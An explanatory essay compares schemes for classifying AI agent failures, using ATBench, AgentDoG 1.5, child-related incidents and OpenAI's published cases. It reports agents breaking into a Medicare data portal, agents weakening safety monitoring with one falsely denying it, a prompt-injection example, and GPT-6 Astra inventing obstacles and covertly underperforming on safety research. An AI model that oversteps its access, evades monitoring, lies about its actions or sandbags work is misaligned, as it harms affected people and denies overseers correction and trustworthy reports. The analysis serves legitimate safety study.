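*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives each failure of an AI agent three labels. The *risk source* is the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe, the *failure mode* is the main unsafe thing the agent did, and the *harm* is the main consequence. There are 8 risk sources, 14 failure modes and 10 harms.

In one example, hidden instructions lead an agent to skip a check and post an unverified summary to a chat group. The source is easy to identify because someone planted the instructions. The failure mode is less clear because the agent left out a required step and also gave people unverified information, which are both listed failure modes. Coders have to choose the one most central to what happened.

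The full set contains 1,000 sessions, 497 of them unsafe. Three graduate students independently labelled 50 of the unsafe sessions. Their labels matched the official labels 84.7 per cent of the time for both source and harm, but only 67.3 per cent for failure mode. These figures don't correct for matches that happen by chance. If all the labels were equally common, the corrected scores would be about 0.83 for source and harm and 0.65 for failure mode.

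The official labels had the same weakness. Reviewers checked all 1,000 sessions and changed only five verdicts on whether a session was safe. But they corrected at least one of the three labels in 129 of the unsafe sessions, about a quarter of them.

The good agreement on risk source is of limited help for diagnosis, because seven of the eight sources are outside the model, such as a malicious user, a misleading web page or a corrupted tool. The eighth, "inherent agent or LLM failures", covers everything that goes wrong inside it. A model trained on a wrong objective and a model trained on too little data would both get this label, although the 2016 scheme puts them in different branches.

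AI models did far worse than the students. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether a session was safe 73.7 per cent of the time, but identified the failure mode in only 13.5 per cent of the unsafe sessions. The best model at this second task, which was much smaller and trained for this kind of work, managed 16.5 per cent. In one case, an agent chose a malicious tool. All four models compared recognised the session as unsafe, but none identified the choice of tool as the failure. Newer models may do better, but a developer who wants a model to sort thousands of incidents should first check its labels against labels assigned by people.

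*ATBench* can't show how many real failures would fit none of its categories. An AI system wrote the sessions, starting each unsafe one from a chosen combination of labels, so every failure already had a category.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) is a better test of coverage because it applies the same scheme to two newer kinds of agent. The original categories didn't fit these agents well enough. For OpenClaw, an agent that works across a user's applications, the paper adds failures such as bypassing a required approval, and for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, it adds destructive changes to a user's files. It also adds a new kind of harm for legal and auditing problems.

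The revision kept the three labels and changed only the categories under each one. Changing the categories lets the scheme keep up with new agents but makes trends harder to follow. Coders using the original list might have recorded skipped approvals as "over-privileged actions". If later coders record them as "approval bypass", over-privileged actions will seem to have become rarer even if agents behave as before.

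### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* analysed reports of 1,331 real incidents involving children, mostly from an incident monitor run by the OECD, an international economic organisation. Two researchers coded the incidents separately, then settled their disagreements. Before that discussion, their agreement on a random sample of 150 incidents, measured by alpha, was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failure modes. The researchers therefore treat their findings about failure modes as provisional.

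Agreement was lowest for categories with disputed boundaries, such as improper and malicious use. These two differ mainly in the user's intent, and a short news report may give little evidence of that.

The coders couldn't assign a harm to the individual child in 112 incidents, or 8.4 per cent. Although causes are usually harder to establish than injuries, every incident has a failure mode, partly because the researchers included only incidents reported in enough detail to code one. Leaving out the least detailed reports makes the scheme's coverage look better than it would be on all the reports that reach a database. The failure modes also include misuse and weak governance, which a reporter can often describe without access to the model.

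The harms occurred most often alongside misuse, poor governance and deployment problems, and less often with defects in the models. If that pattern is right, the 2016 scheme would leave out many of these incidents, because it covers neither misuse nor governance. But reporters can see how a school used a system much more easily than they can see its training data, so the pattern may partly reflect what gets into the news.

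The technical label may explain little about a failure. In 2025 a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders recorded a failure of robustness, but they also noted that the error was ordinary and that no one was required to confirm the alarm before armed police responded. A better detector would make such alarms rarer, but a person checking the picture could have stopped the police response.

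### Sorting OpenAI's incidents

AI developers should be able to provide better evidence than newspapers, because they have transcripts and training records. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so they can't show how often its agents misbehave, but researchers can use them to test whether the schemes can classify failures of recent agents.

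In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the government didn't learn of this until September. ABC News reported that on 20 October OpenAI described two more cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

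The table applies the definitions from Amodei and colleagues' 2016 paper, the 2017 gridworlds and the 2021 scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Incident | 2016 scheme | 2017 gridworlds | 2021 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the portal | Side effect, reward hacking, unsafe exploration or distributional shift | Specification or robustness | Alignment, monitoring and systemic safety |
| Weakening the monitoring | Side effect or distributional shift | Specification or robustness | Alignment and monitoring |
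| Denying it afterwards | No clear place | Specification or robustness | Monitoring, as a problem of honesty |

The break-in could fall into any of four categories in the 2016 scheme, depending on why the agent did it. If nothing in training discouraged entering other people's systems, the break-in was a side effect. If the agent was looking for a way to score well without doing its task, it was reward hacking. If the agent was trying actions to find out what they did, it was unsafe exploration. If training had taught the agent to stay out of such systems but it didn't recognise this as one, it was distributional shift.

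The gridworld test classifies a failure by whether the training reward matched what the designers wanted. If OpenAI's training penalised agents for tampering with monitoring, the two agents that weakened monitoring may have misread their instructions, which would be a robustness problem. If OpenAI rewarded them only for finishing tasks, the failure would be a specification problem. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been persistent in a "benign" way, but it had no satisfying explanation and could not say with confidence which label was right.

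The 2021 column is easier to fill because it lists kinds of research that could help. Alignment research could make an agent less likely to try to break in, monitoring could detect the attempt, and systemic safety could strengthen the portal's defences. All three apply whatever the cause, so they don't help an engineer find it. Sorting by remedy also works here, since blocking agents from changing the monitoring settings would probably have stopped both October cases.

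### Worse work on safety research

OpenAI reported a stranger failure in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when it helped with some safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference between the two.

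The tasks were matched, so a general lack of skill can't explain the gap. The gap widened during reinforcement learning, and the model tended to do worse when it had expressed ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

The training reward may have favoured quietly doing less, which would make this a specification problem. Alternatively, the model may have learned from a sound reward to avoid harmful work, then carried that habit over to safety research that looked harmful, which would be goal misgeneralisation. Some of the research did look harmful, since it included teaching models to evade monitors. The link with ethical doubts fits the second explanation better, but a faulty reward could also have produced it. OpenAI would have to change the reward to fix a specification problem, but it might address goal misgeneralisation by adding training examples in which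 the model states its objection openly.

It is unclear how much of the gap counts as failure. OpenAI thinks openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. On those tasks, the low score may be acceptable, and the fault is that the model hid what it was doing. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, so assurance also failed, whatever caused the behaviour.

An engineer entering this case in an incident database could fill in the failure mode (the model did worse work without disclosing it). The engineer could also note that the problem grew during reinforcement learning and that the monitors missed it, but would have to leave the mechanism field blank.
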